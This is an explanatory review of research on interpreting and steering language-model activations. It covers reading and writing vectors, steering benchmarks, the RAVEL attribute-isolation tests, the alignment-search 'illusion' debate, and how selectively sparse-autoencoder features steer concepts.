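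The search can also produce an effect that the network doesn't normally have, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda pointed out in 2023. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but a nonzero value would change the later layers' answer. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect. Swapping along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with (1, 0) as the base and (−1, 0) as the source, gives (0, −1), which flips the answer even though the network was not using this direction to represent sentiment.

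### Why reading and writing vectors differ

Park and colleagues' theory explains how the two kinds of vector are related at a language model's last step. There, the model compares the final activation λ with a vector γ(y) for each word y:

P(y) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y))

One way to define a concept is by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed from English into both languages at once.

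The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If these differences point the same way for all such pairs, their common direction γ̄ reads gender from the activation. A vector λ̄ writes concept W and leaves a separable concept Z alone if

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

The corrected vector in the first section met the same conditions. The reading vector comes from differences between words and the writing vector from differences between contexts, so they need not be equal.

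The angles between reading vectors also mean nothing by themselves. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and all the activations by the transpose of its inverse leaves every probability unchanged, but it can change an overlap of 0.6 between two reading vectors to 0 or 0.9. For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

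Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They call it a *causal inner product*:

⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0

The matrix M also turns each reading vector into its writing vector, λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W. In the running example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). It turns the sentiment reading vector (1, 0) into (1, −0.75) and the formality reading vector (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1.25), so the same matrix corrects both.

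Nobody has a list of all the concepts needed to calculate M, so Park and colleagues estimate it as Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Even with this assumption, the theory leaves one free number per dimension, which they set by convention.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, the word pairs shared a direction much more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most concept directions were also nearly perpendicular to each other under the estimated inner product, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this happens practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space typically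 overlap by only about 0.016, so near-zero overlaps are weak evidence.

The steering results are more informative. Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, as predicted. However, this guarantee covers only the odds of a capital letter within each gender. For the prompt "Long live the", the unedited model preferred "king" to "King" but "Queen" to "queen". A small step along the gender vector therefore moved its top prediction from "king" to "Queen", which changed the capitalisation without violating the theorem. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states a stronger requirement for other attributes z, which this example breaks:

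Pr(z | ℓ + αv) = Pr(z | ℓ)

Here ℓ is the activation and v is the vector for the target attribute. When Park and colleagues doubled the step, "queen" overtook "Queen", which their theorem doesn't allow. The change in odds between the two words may have been tiny.

The theory has two larger limits. It needs suitable word pairs, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that concepts like truthfulness don't have any. It also covers only the final layer, where the activation directly sets the probabilities of the next word. No layers come after it, so an edit there can't show that the model uses the new value in later computation.

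### Learning from differences between texts

Clean pairs that differ in a single concept can be hard to collect. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs that may differ in several unknown concepts. They subtract one activation from the other, which cancels every concept the texts share, and train an autoencoder on the differences:

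δz = z̃ − z = Aδc

Here z and z̃ are the two activations, δc lists the changes in the concepts, and each column of A is the vector for one concept. The autoencoder has to reconstruct δz while using as few active variables as possible.

For example, suppose each pair differs in either sentiment or formality, but not both. Variables that match the concepts need one active value per pair, while variables that each mix both concepts need two. The limit on active variables therefore favours the true concepts, much as pairs of images with few changes did in the previous section. Joshi and colleagues prove that the decoder's columns equal the concept vectors, up to order and scale, under four assumptions:

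- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- No combination of changes in the varying concepts cancels out, so there can be at most as many of these concepts as dimensions.
- The changes in the data point in enough different directions to cover all the varying concepts.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it fixed between them change all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

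With only the first three, the method recovers the concepts as a mixture.

The requirement of continuous changes is hard to apply to concepts with two values. If sentiment and formality can only flip, a mixed variable needs only one active value to represent a pair in which both flip. Joshi and colleagues mention a weaker condition that is also sufficient. In this two-concept example, the true variables use fewer active values than the mixed ones only if single flips are more common than double flips.

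Tests of sparse shift autoencoders used the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). When two concepts were correlated but only one changed in each pair of texts, sparse shift autoencoders scored 0.90, a large public sparse autoencoder (SAE) 0.58, and a linear probe 0.77. On texts about refusal, sparse shift autoencoders scored 0.62, the public SAE 0.61, and the probe 0.90. The comparison lacks a random baseline, which is needed for an MCC based on this many variables.

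The steering test can detect some side effects. Joshi and colleagues compared each learned vector with the actual difference between two texts that differ in one concept. A vector mixed with another concept scores lower. In the running example, (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the true vector (1, −0.75). Higher MCC generally went with higher similarity, and an English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects. But when Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more variables than the theory assumes, steering improved while MCC fell substantially. They don't claim their method is better than ordinary SAEs in general.

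### Success on the target

*AxBench* compares how well methods detect concepts and how well they steer towards them. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Detection scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

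| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well. The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high at steering. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It was the only steering vector to come near fine-tuning, but asking the model for the concept in the prompt worked best.

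Jørgensen and Hansen think these results understate how well SAEs can steer, although they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as the fine-tuned adapter in *AxBench*, though still less well than prompting. Filtering features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference. Poor descriptions of the features thus explain part of the earlier failure. However, the method keeps the concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, so someone who needs to steer one particular concept may not find a match.

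Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report the highest success rate, in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, consisting of fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and attachments to places. Half of their training prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and the other half did not. An earlier method, which always read the activation at the marker that closes the header of the model's reply, succeeded on 49.3% of the concepts. Reading the activation two tokens earlier raised the average to 61.3%. The rate rose from 10.3% to 74.5% for fears but fell from 99.0% to 72.5% for moods.

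Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose the token at each layer with the highest attention to the added instruction. This raised the success rate to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention, since the instruction affects some prompts more than others. With these changes and a new way of choosing layers, the full method steered about 95% of the concepts. Many of the earlier failures came from the way researchers extracted the vectors, so a failure to steer a concept is weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

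The 95% is the share of answers that express the target concept, and it doesn't measure what else changed. All the positive prompts, and none of the others, told the model to take on the concept, so the vector for fear of marriage may also contain a general tendency to play a role. That tendency would not lower the success rate and might raise it. Contrasting the positive prompts with prompts about a person without this fear would help remove this tendency. *AxBench* also checks fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction. With every method it tested, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. But a fluent, relevant answer would still get full marks if steering had also made it less honest.

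### Many vectors for one concept

Different data or methods usually give different vectors for the same concept. Braun used seven types of prompt to make steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, but the prompt types worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no experiment on outputs could single out one steering vector. Adding a small multiple α of a vector v to the activations changes the next-token logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each activation coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect under this approximation. This is correct for one prompt, but J changes with the prompt, so the network must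 have a direction v₀ that satisfies the condition for every prompt. To estimate how many such directions there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath count the directions in which activations barely vary over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the count would be high whether or not the remaining directions affect the output. They acknowledge that they have not verified that the directions they count have no effect on the output.

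In their experiments, they made steering vectors for five traits, including sentiment and formality, in a Llama and a Qwen model, then added random perpendicular vectors to them. Classifiers of the generated text found little difference in the target trait, but adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits by 54 to 105% as much as steering itself had.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change is smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two changes was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But replacing the steering vector also removes it, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. A network that is equally sensitive in every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71. The Qwen results look like those of a network that is fully sensitive to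 the added vectors. In Llama the ratio was lower, 0.47 to 0.68, largely because the logits responded more to the steering vector than to the perpendicular ones.

So these vectors are interchangeable if one measures only the target trait, but not if one considers everything the model might say. The same is true in the first section's example, where any vector (1, t) raises the sentiment reading by exactly 1 and changes formality by 0.6 + 0.8t. The change in formality is 0 for t = −0.75, 0.6 for t = 0 and 1.4 for t = 1. All three vectors score the same on a test of sentiment alone, so choosing between them requires measuring formality too.

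## Testing whether one attribute of an entity can be changed alone

A language model can answer separate questions about a city's continent, country and language, so researchers can edit one of these facts and check whether the others change. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark on this idea. Its score gives equal weight to whether the target attribute changes and whether the others stay the same.

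### Giving Paris the continent of Tokyo

Suppose a researcher has found a feature that seems to encode a city's continent. An interchange intervention takes the feature's value at the last token of the city's name in "Tokyo is a large city" and inserts it at the last token of "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of". The model's answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the feature encodes more than the continent.

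Call Paris the base, Tokyo the source and A the target attribute. Huang and colleagues compute two scores over many such swaps:

Cause = P(answer about A is the source's value)

Iso = average over other attributes B of P(answer about B is the base's value)

The benchmark score is ½(Cause + Iso), expressed here as a percentage.

An intervention that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 100, so it scores 50. These values are exact if the two entities always differ in the target attribute and the unedited model answers every question correctly. A swap that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also scores 50, with a Cause of 100 and an Iso of 0. So does a swap that transfers all the attributes together on only some inputs. For example, if it works on 30% of them, Cause is 30 and Iso is 70.

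Scores therefore need to be well above 50 to show selectivity. A score below 50 suggests that the edited model often gives answers that fit neither entity. For example, an unselective swap scores 40 if 20% of the answers about each attribute fit neither city.

### The results for Llama2-7B

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes each. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on entities and question templates for which its average accuracy was 94 to 97% before any edit. They tested each method on entities left out of its training data, and separately on entities from the training data in new question templates.

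One of the methods was distributed alignment search, the subspace search from the previous section. Its ordinary form trains only on questions about the target attribute. Huang and colleagues introduced the multi-task version, which adds a loss for the answers that should stay the same:

L = L_cause + average over other attributes B of L_iso(B)

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the edited model gives to the desired answer. For example, if the continent swap gives "Asia" a probability of 0.9 but "French" only 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.11. If language is the only other attribute, the multi-task loss adds 2.30, which strongly pushes training toward a different subspace.

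The table gives the main scores. The Cause and Iso columns are averages of the published results over the five entity types.

| Method | Cause, new entities | Iso, new entities | Score, new entities | Cause, new contexts | Iso, new contexts | Score, new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing (ideal case) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Replace the whole activation | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
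| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Alignment search | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task alignment search | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) did slightly worse than changing nothing. It was small, with 16,384 features, and its imperfect reconstruction altered the activation even before the swap. Multi-task search did best, but on new entities it changed the target attribute only about a third of the time. Its advantage was in leaving other attributes unchanged. On cities, for example, adding the isolation terms raised the score for preserving other attributes (Iso) from 51.3 to 89.8 but lowered the score for changing the target (Cause) from 73.0 to 57.1.

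For new verbs, the multi-task version had a Cause of 8.8 and an Iso of 90.2, which gives a score of 49.5. Ordinary search transferred a verb's past tense 92% of the time, but its Iso was only 11.9, so it was mostly transferring the whole verb. There is little reason for a model to store a past tense separately from its verb, and isolating it may not be a sensible goal.

The successful features also spanned many dimensions rather than a single direction. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096. For most attributes, the alignment searches did best with a large subspace, such as one with 512 or 2,048 dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

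### Which attributes come apart

A city's language and continent could be changed separately. Multi-task training reduced most side effects between city attributes, but changing a city's country still tended to change its language, and vice versa. The same was true of latitude and longitude.

Correlation is an obvious explanation for country and language, but a weaker one for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as less correlated than the other pairs they discuss. Perhaps the model represents latitude and longitude in a similar way because both are numbers.

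Some of the side effects the benchmark measures come from its questions. Time zones often have names like "Europe/Paris", which begin with the continent, so changing the continent can also change the time zone answer. The benchmark also tests whether attributes are represented separately, not whether the answers are coherent. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, it counts the change of continent as a side effect, even though the move entails it.

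How separable an attribute appears also depends on which layer is edited. For the country feature found by multi-task search, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. In the earliest layers, editing features did not transfer the country for unseen cities.

### Is the method or the model at fault?

Huang and colleagues found that the same pairs of attributes were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives. This suggests that the model itself links the attributes. For example, later layers might compute the language from the country, so any successful change of country would also change the language.

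But all five methods swap values by perpendicular projection, so they read and write with the same vectors. Suppose later layers read two attributes with vectors r₁ and r₂, and let P be the projection onto the swapped subspace. To transfer the first attribute exactly and never affect the second, the swap needs Pr₁ = r₁ and Pr₂ = 0. Then

r₁·r₂ = (Pr₁)·r₂ = r₁·(Pr₂) = 0

so an exact swap is possible only if the reading vectors are perpendicular.

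In the first section's example, the sentiment and formality directions overlap by 0.6. The only direction that never changes formality is (0.8, −0.6). Take a base with sentiment 2 and formality 2, and a source with sentiment −1 and formality 4. A swap along this direction keeps formality at 2 but sets sentiment to −2.2 instead of −1. The first section's corrected swap, which reads with (1, 0) and writes with (1, −0.75), sets sentiment to exactly −1 and also keeps formality at 2. The model's concepts are therefore separable, but a perpendicular swap can't separate them exactly. Since *RAVEL* scores words rather than exact numbers, a small error may not affect the score, but the error from a large overlap could be mistaken for a limit of the model.

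The choice of token matters too. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the subspace to edit from a description such as "the country of a city". On Llama3-8B, this raised the average score from 76.0 for multi-task search to 84.7. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8 to 70.8 and Iso from 77.9 to 93.9. Some of the failures in the 2024 tests therefore probably came from always editing the last token of the name.

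The new method often read an attribute from the last token of the source's name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base's name. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on this mismatch, at least for cities, where a version trained to treat the two prompts alike averaged 83.9, slightly more than the unrestricted version's 82.4. Its overall score fell to 76.9, mainly because it did badly on verbs.

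Sun and colleagues found that their method still learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, in a different model from the one Huang and colleagues used. This makes it more plausible that the model itself explains the similarity. As with steering, though, failing to find separate subspaces is only weak evidence that the model lacks them.

### Newer versions of the test

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes three city attributes from *RAVEL*. Half of the questions in this task are about the edited attribute and half are about another, so changing nothing again scores about 50. The table gives the scores at the best layer, first for Gemma-2 2B and then for Llama-3.1 8B.

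| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Selected neurons | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

Mueller and colleagues see general evidence that the attributes can be separated. The evidence is convincing for continents but much less so for countries. A score of 67 could mean that the edit changes the country about two thirds of the time and leaves other answers unchanged about as often, or that it never affects other answers but changes the country only a third of the time. Replacing the whole activation can score above 50, probably because some pairs of cities share an attribute.

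The SAE features did no better overall than the model's own neurons, the individual coordinates of its activations. These were large public SAEs, so the weak result in 2024 wasn't only due to a small SAE. A poor choice of features is also a less likely explanation, because the same procedure selected both the neurons and the SAE features, using examples of the desired answers.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, tests country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. It transfers SAE feature values at the last token of the name and leaves out the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because adding it back would restore information about the base entity that the swap can't change. As a reference point, it trained a multi-task search for all the attributes jointly, which scored 0.87. This is far above the 2024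 scores, but SAEBench leaves out hard cases such as latitude, longitude and verbs.

A high SAE score can also require many features. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that some SAEs matched or beat its method on this test, but only with more than 1,000 features active at once. An edit that uses so many features is harder to interpret. *C²R* (2026) changes SAE training to reduce two common defects: one concept splitting into several features, and a specific feature replacing a general one on some inputs. Both defects became less common, but the score on this test stayed about the same as with ordinary training, so reducing them doesn't necessarily make attributes easier to change alone.

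Recent work has also reduced the labelling that alignment search needs. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) list the possible answers, state how a swap should affect them, and take the target probabilities from the model. The targets are the model's probabilities on the source prompt if the question concerns the edited attribute, and on the base prompt otherwise. The method performed on par with supervised alignment across the *MIB* tasks, without correct answers or hand-picked pairs of prompts. However, matching the older method's average doesn't show whether country and language can be separated.

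### Isolation that loses the target

Multi-task search can satisfy most of its training objective by barely changing the target attribute. In the 2024 results for new contexts, its language feature had an Iso of 90.3 and a Cause of 20.0. The score was 55.2 even though four out of five attempts to change the language failed.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this failure in Llama-3.1-8B. Their multi-task language feature gave the right result for only 14.3% of held-out swaps, even though training used five target examples for every example about another attribute. To find out where the feature worked, they tried swaps between all pairs of inputs in a sample and linked two inputs if swaps worked in both directions. They then searched for groups, or *buckets*, in which at least 98% of pairs were linked.

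Only about 10% of pairs were linked. The search found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps within each bucket worked about 98% of the time, but swaps among the remaining cities rarely worked. A classifier could predict an input's bucket from SAE features with 90% accuracy, so the grouping wasn't due to chance in the sample. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated language only by reducing its representation to a few coarse clusters.

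Even this may overstate the feature's effect. After a swap between two English-speaking cities, the right answer is still "English", so an edit that did nothing would also succeed. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 20% Spanish-speaking, 13% of random pairs would share one of these languages, which is close to the overall success rate of 14.3%. The 98% within buckets therefore isn't evidence that the feature can change a city's language. Testing that requires the success rate on pairs whose languages differ.

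Sorting inputs in this way is still useful, because an average can hide a clear boundary between inputs where an explanation holds and inputs where it fails. In another task, Li and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct uses position to find a person in a list of ten short statements. The explanation held for statements near the beginning or end of the list, but not for those in the middle. A claim that one attribute can be changed alone could similarly be limited to the inputs on which it holds, provided that the successful swaps are ones that should change the answer.

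### Can the search create its own effect?

Alignment search can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an "interpretability illusion".

Their simplest network copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit normally carries the number, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. Let the base have x = 1 and the source x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged.

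Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave something to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used alignment search to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from a sentence with the opposite order should make the model favour "John".

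Makelov and colleagues measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning that the preference disappeared. In the hidden units of one layer, swapping along the learned direction scored 46.7%, but swapping all the units together scored −8%, meaning the preference grew slightly. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this space have no effect on the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction lying in those dimensions, the score fell to 13.5%. The removed part had no effect of its own, so it seems to have mainly switched on a normally inactive route.

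By contrast, a direction in the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs, achieved 140.7%, and still achieved 127.5% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues consider residual-stream directions less prone to the problem. This makes the problem somewhat less of a concern for *RAVEL*, which edits the residual stream, but the much larger subspaces *RAVEL* uses also give a search more freedom than a single direction does.

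Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed alignment search, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the third unit in the small network also fails the removal test, even though everyone agrees that it carries the number. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output turns that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along the new vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

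The result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. A swap along a direction should use a vector of length 1, here (0, 2, 1)/√5, which gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make their case stronger, but in a direct comparison of the two swaps it removes the apparent failure. Their broader doubt about the example still holds, because the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also leaves a remainder that points along (0, 2, 1), so it passes the rescaled test too. With a single output, the test can't distinguish the two directions. GPT-2's layers have many outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

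Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The hidden-layer swap changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with success rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. They regard the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such a rate can be misleading, because several components often contribute to one answer. A component matters if swapping it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if that swap alone rarely changes the answer.

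The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason to exclude such directions from a description of the network. The route an edit takes through the network may not matter to someone who only wants to change a city's continent, as long as the other answers stay the same. But it matters a great deal for the claim that the network stores the continent separately, because a high *RAVEL* score could come from a route that the network uses only when edited.

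More flexible methods need more safeguards against scoring well without isolating an attribute. The network that Sun and colleagues trained could have learned to get high Cause and Iso scores by checking which attribute the question asked about and editing the activation only if it was the target attribute, so they kept this information from the network. They also required each edited token to take its value from a single source token. Before they enforced this rule, three versions of the method all scored about 94% on occupations, but one of them had mixed values from many tokens and failed completely once the rule applied.

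## Features that look separate but change several concepts

The methods that did best on *RAVEL* were trained on examples of the right answers. Researchers who steer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually just find a feature that is active when a concept is present and turn it up. Using sentences whose concepts they controlled, Mueller and colleagues found that turning up a feature that responds to only one concept can also change others.

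### Sentences with four known concepts

The researchers used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. These four concepts have 11 possible values in total.

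The grammar also let the researchers control how often two values occurred together. In the main experiments, they raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training sentences from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a feature that mixed the two would score worse on them.

They studied two language models, the very small Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four types of autoencoder on each:

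- ReLU SAEs, the type described in the first section.
- Top-K SAEs, which keep the 128 most active features and set the rest to zero.
- SpADE, whose features respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point.
- Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of texts.

The sparse shift autoencoders used each model's final layer and the others used its middle layer, so differences between the types may be partly due to the choice of layer.

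### One concept, about ten features

Most features looked well separated on the correlational scores. Disentanglement was high for every type of autoencoder, meaning that most features mattered for only one concept. Simple probes could also predict all the concepts from the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for probes and SpADE stayed steady until the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data exceeded 0.5.

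Completeness, however, was low, because the information about each concept was spread over many features. To measure this, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. With most autoencoders, the probes improved little beyond about ten features, but with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50. The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, since about half of their features were active at a time.

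Based on these results, the researchers predicted that steering with a single feature might not change a concept enough, because the feature holds only part of the concept's code. They expected it not to disturb other concepts, because it carries little information about them.

### Steering the best feature

For each of the 11 values, the researchers chose the feature whose activity correlated most with it. They set this feature to five times its highest value in the training data and ran the rest of the model. They also added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that only the steering could change the result. They then used linear probes on the final layer to measure the change in the *log-odds* of every value, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probe's probability for that value.

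Let Δ(i→j) be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the feature for value i. Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

selectivity of feature i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(i→j)|

independence of value i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(j→i)|

Both sums run over the values of the other concepts. If i is science, the sums leave out news and fantasy, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. *Feature selectivity* is high when a feature moves its own value much more than it moves the other concepts. *Concept independence* is high when a value responds to its own feature much more than to the features for other concepts.

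The table gives the average scores. In each cell, the first number is for a correlation of 0.1 between science and positive sentiment in the training data, and the second is for a correlation of 0.9.

| Autoencoder | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.76 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
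| Sparse shift | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the values of the other concepts together moved about 3.4 times as much as the target. Suppose the feature for science raises the log-odds of science by 2 and has these side effects:

| Concept | Changes in log-odds | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | active +1.0, passive −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Tense | present +0.8, past −0.8 | 1.6 |
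| Sentiment | positive +1.5, neutral −0.7, negative −1.1 | 3.3 |

The side effects add up to 6.9, so the selectivity is 2/6.9 = 0.29. On average, each of the seven other values moved about half as much as science did. If the researchers had measured only sentiment, the same feature would have scored 2/3.3 = 0.61. The score also counts a change in voice or tense twice, because one of the two values must fall when the other rises.

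Selectivity therefore can't be compared between studies that measure different numbers of values, and a score of 1 isn't perfect. In this study, a feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on its concept. The ReLU features averaged about twice that, while the best average, 0.84 for Top-K SAEs on Pythia, was much higher. The most selective single feature in the table's experiments scored 1.29, so its side effects still added up to 78% of its effect on the target, or about a tenth of that effect for each value.

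Steering raised the target concept as intended, but it also changed other concepts, contrary to the prediction. Correlated training data don't seem to be the main cause, since these side effects were common even at a correlation of 0.1. At higher correlations, selectivity sometimes improved and sometimes worsened.

The probes on the final layer did no better than chance at reading concepts they weren't trained on, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that the probes didn't cause the side effects. But they checked this on ordinary sentences, which produce very different activations from those with one feature at five times its usual maximum. The examples of steered text are also hard to judge. With the science feature turned up, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder, which is more scientific but also sadder than the original story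 about a box of pencils. Pythia's text was too repetitive to show much sentiment.

The researchers also note that the generated sentences are much narrower than ordinary text and that they tested only four concepts, all with separate categories. Concepts should be easier to separate in a narrow data set, so the side effects are still a warning for harder cases, although the exact scores may not carry over to them.

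### Effects that add but still overlap

One possible explanation for the side effects is that features interfere with each other in later layers. The researchers tested for this by steering two features, A and B, first separately and then together. They call the features *disjoint* with respect to value i if

Δ(A and B → i) = Δ(A → i) + Δ(B → i)

In other words, the effect of steering both is the sum of the separate effects. The test covered five steering strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's maximum activity. For science and positive sentiment, the predicted sums matched the measured changes almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder in the table.

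Features can pass this test and still both be unselective. Recall the sentiment and formality readers from the first section, which overlap by 0.6:

| Vector added | Sentiment | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reader, (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| Formality reader, (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | +1 |
| Both, (1.6, 0.8) | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The effects add exactly, yet each vector changes both concepts. In a linear system, the effects of any two vectors add, however much the vectors overlap. Additive effects therefore show only that the two features have no nonlinear interaction on the measured concepts. They don't establish that the features work in separate subspaces, which is what Mueller and colleagues conclude from their test.

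Additivity is nearly automatic for the sparse shift autoencoders because they edit the final layer, the same layer the linear probes read. It is more surprising for the other types, because their edits pass through half of the model's layers before reaching the probes.

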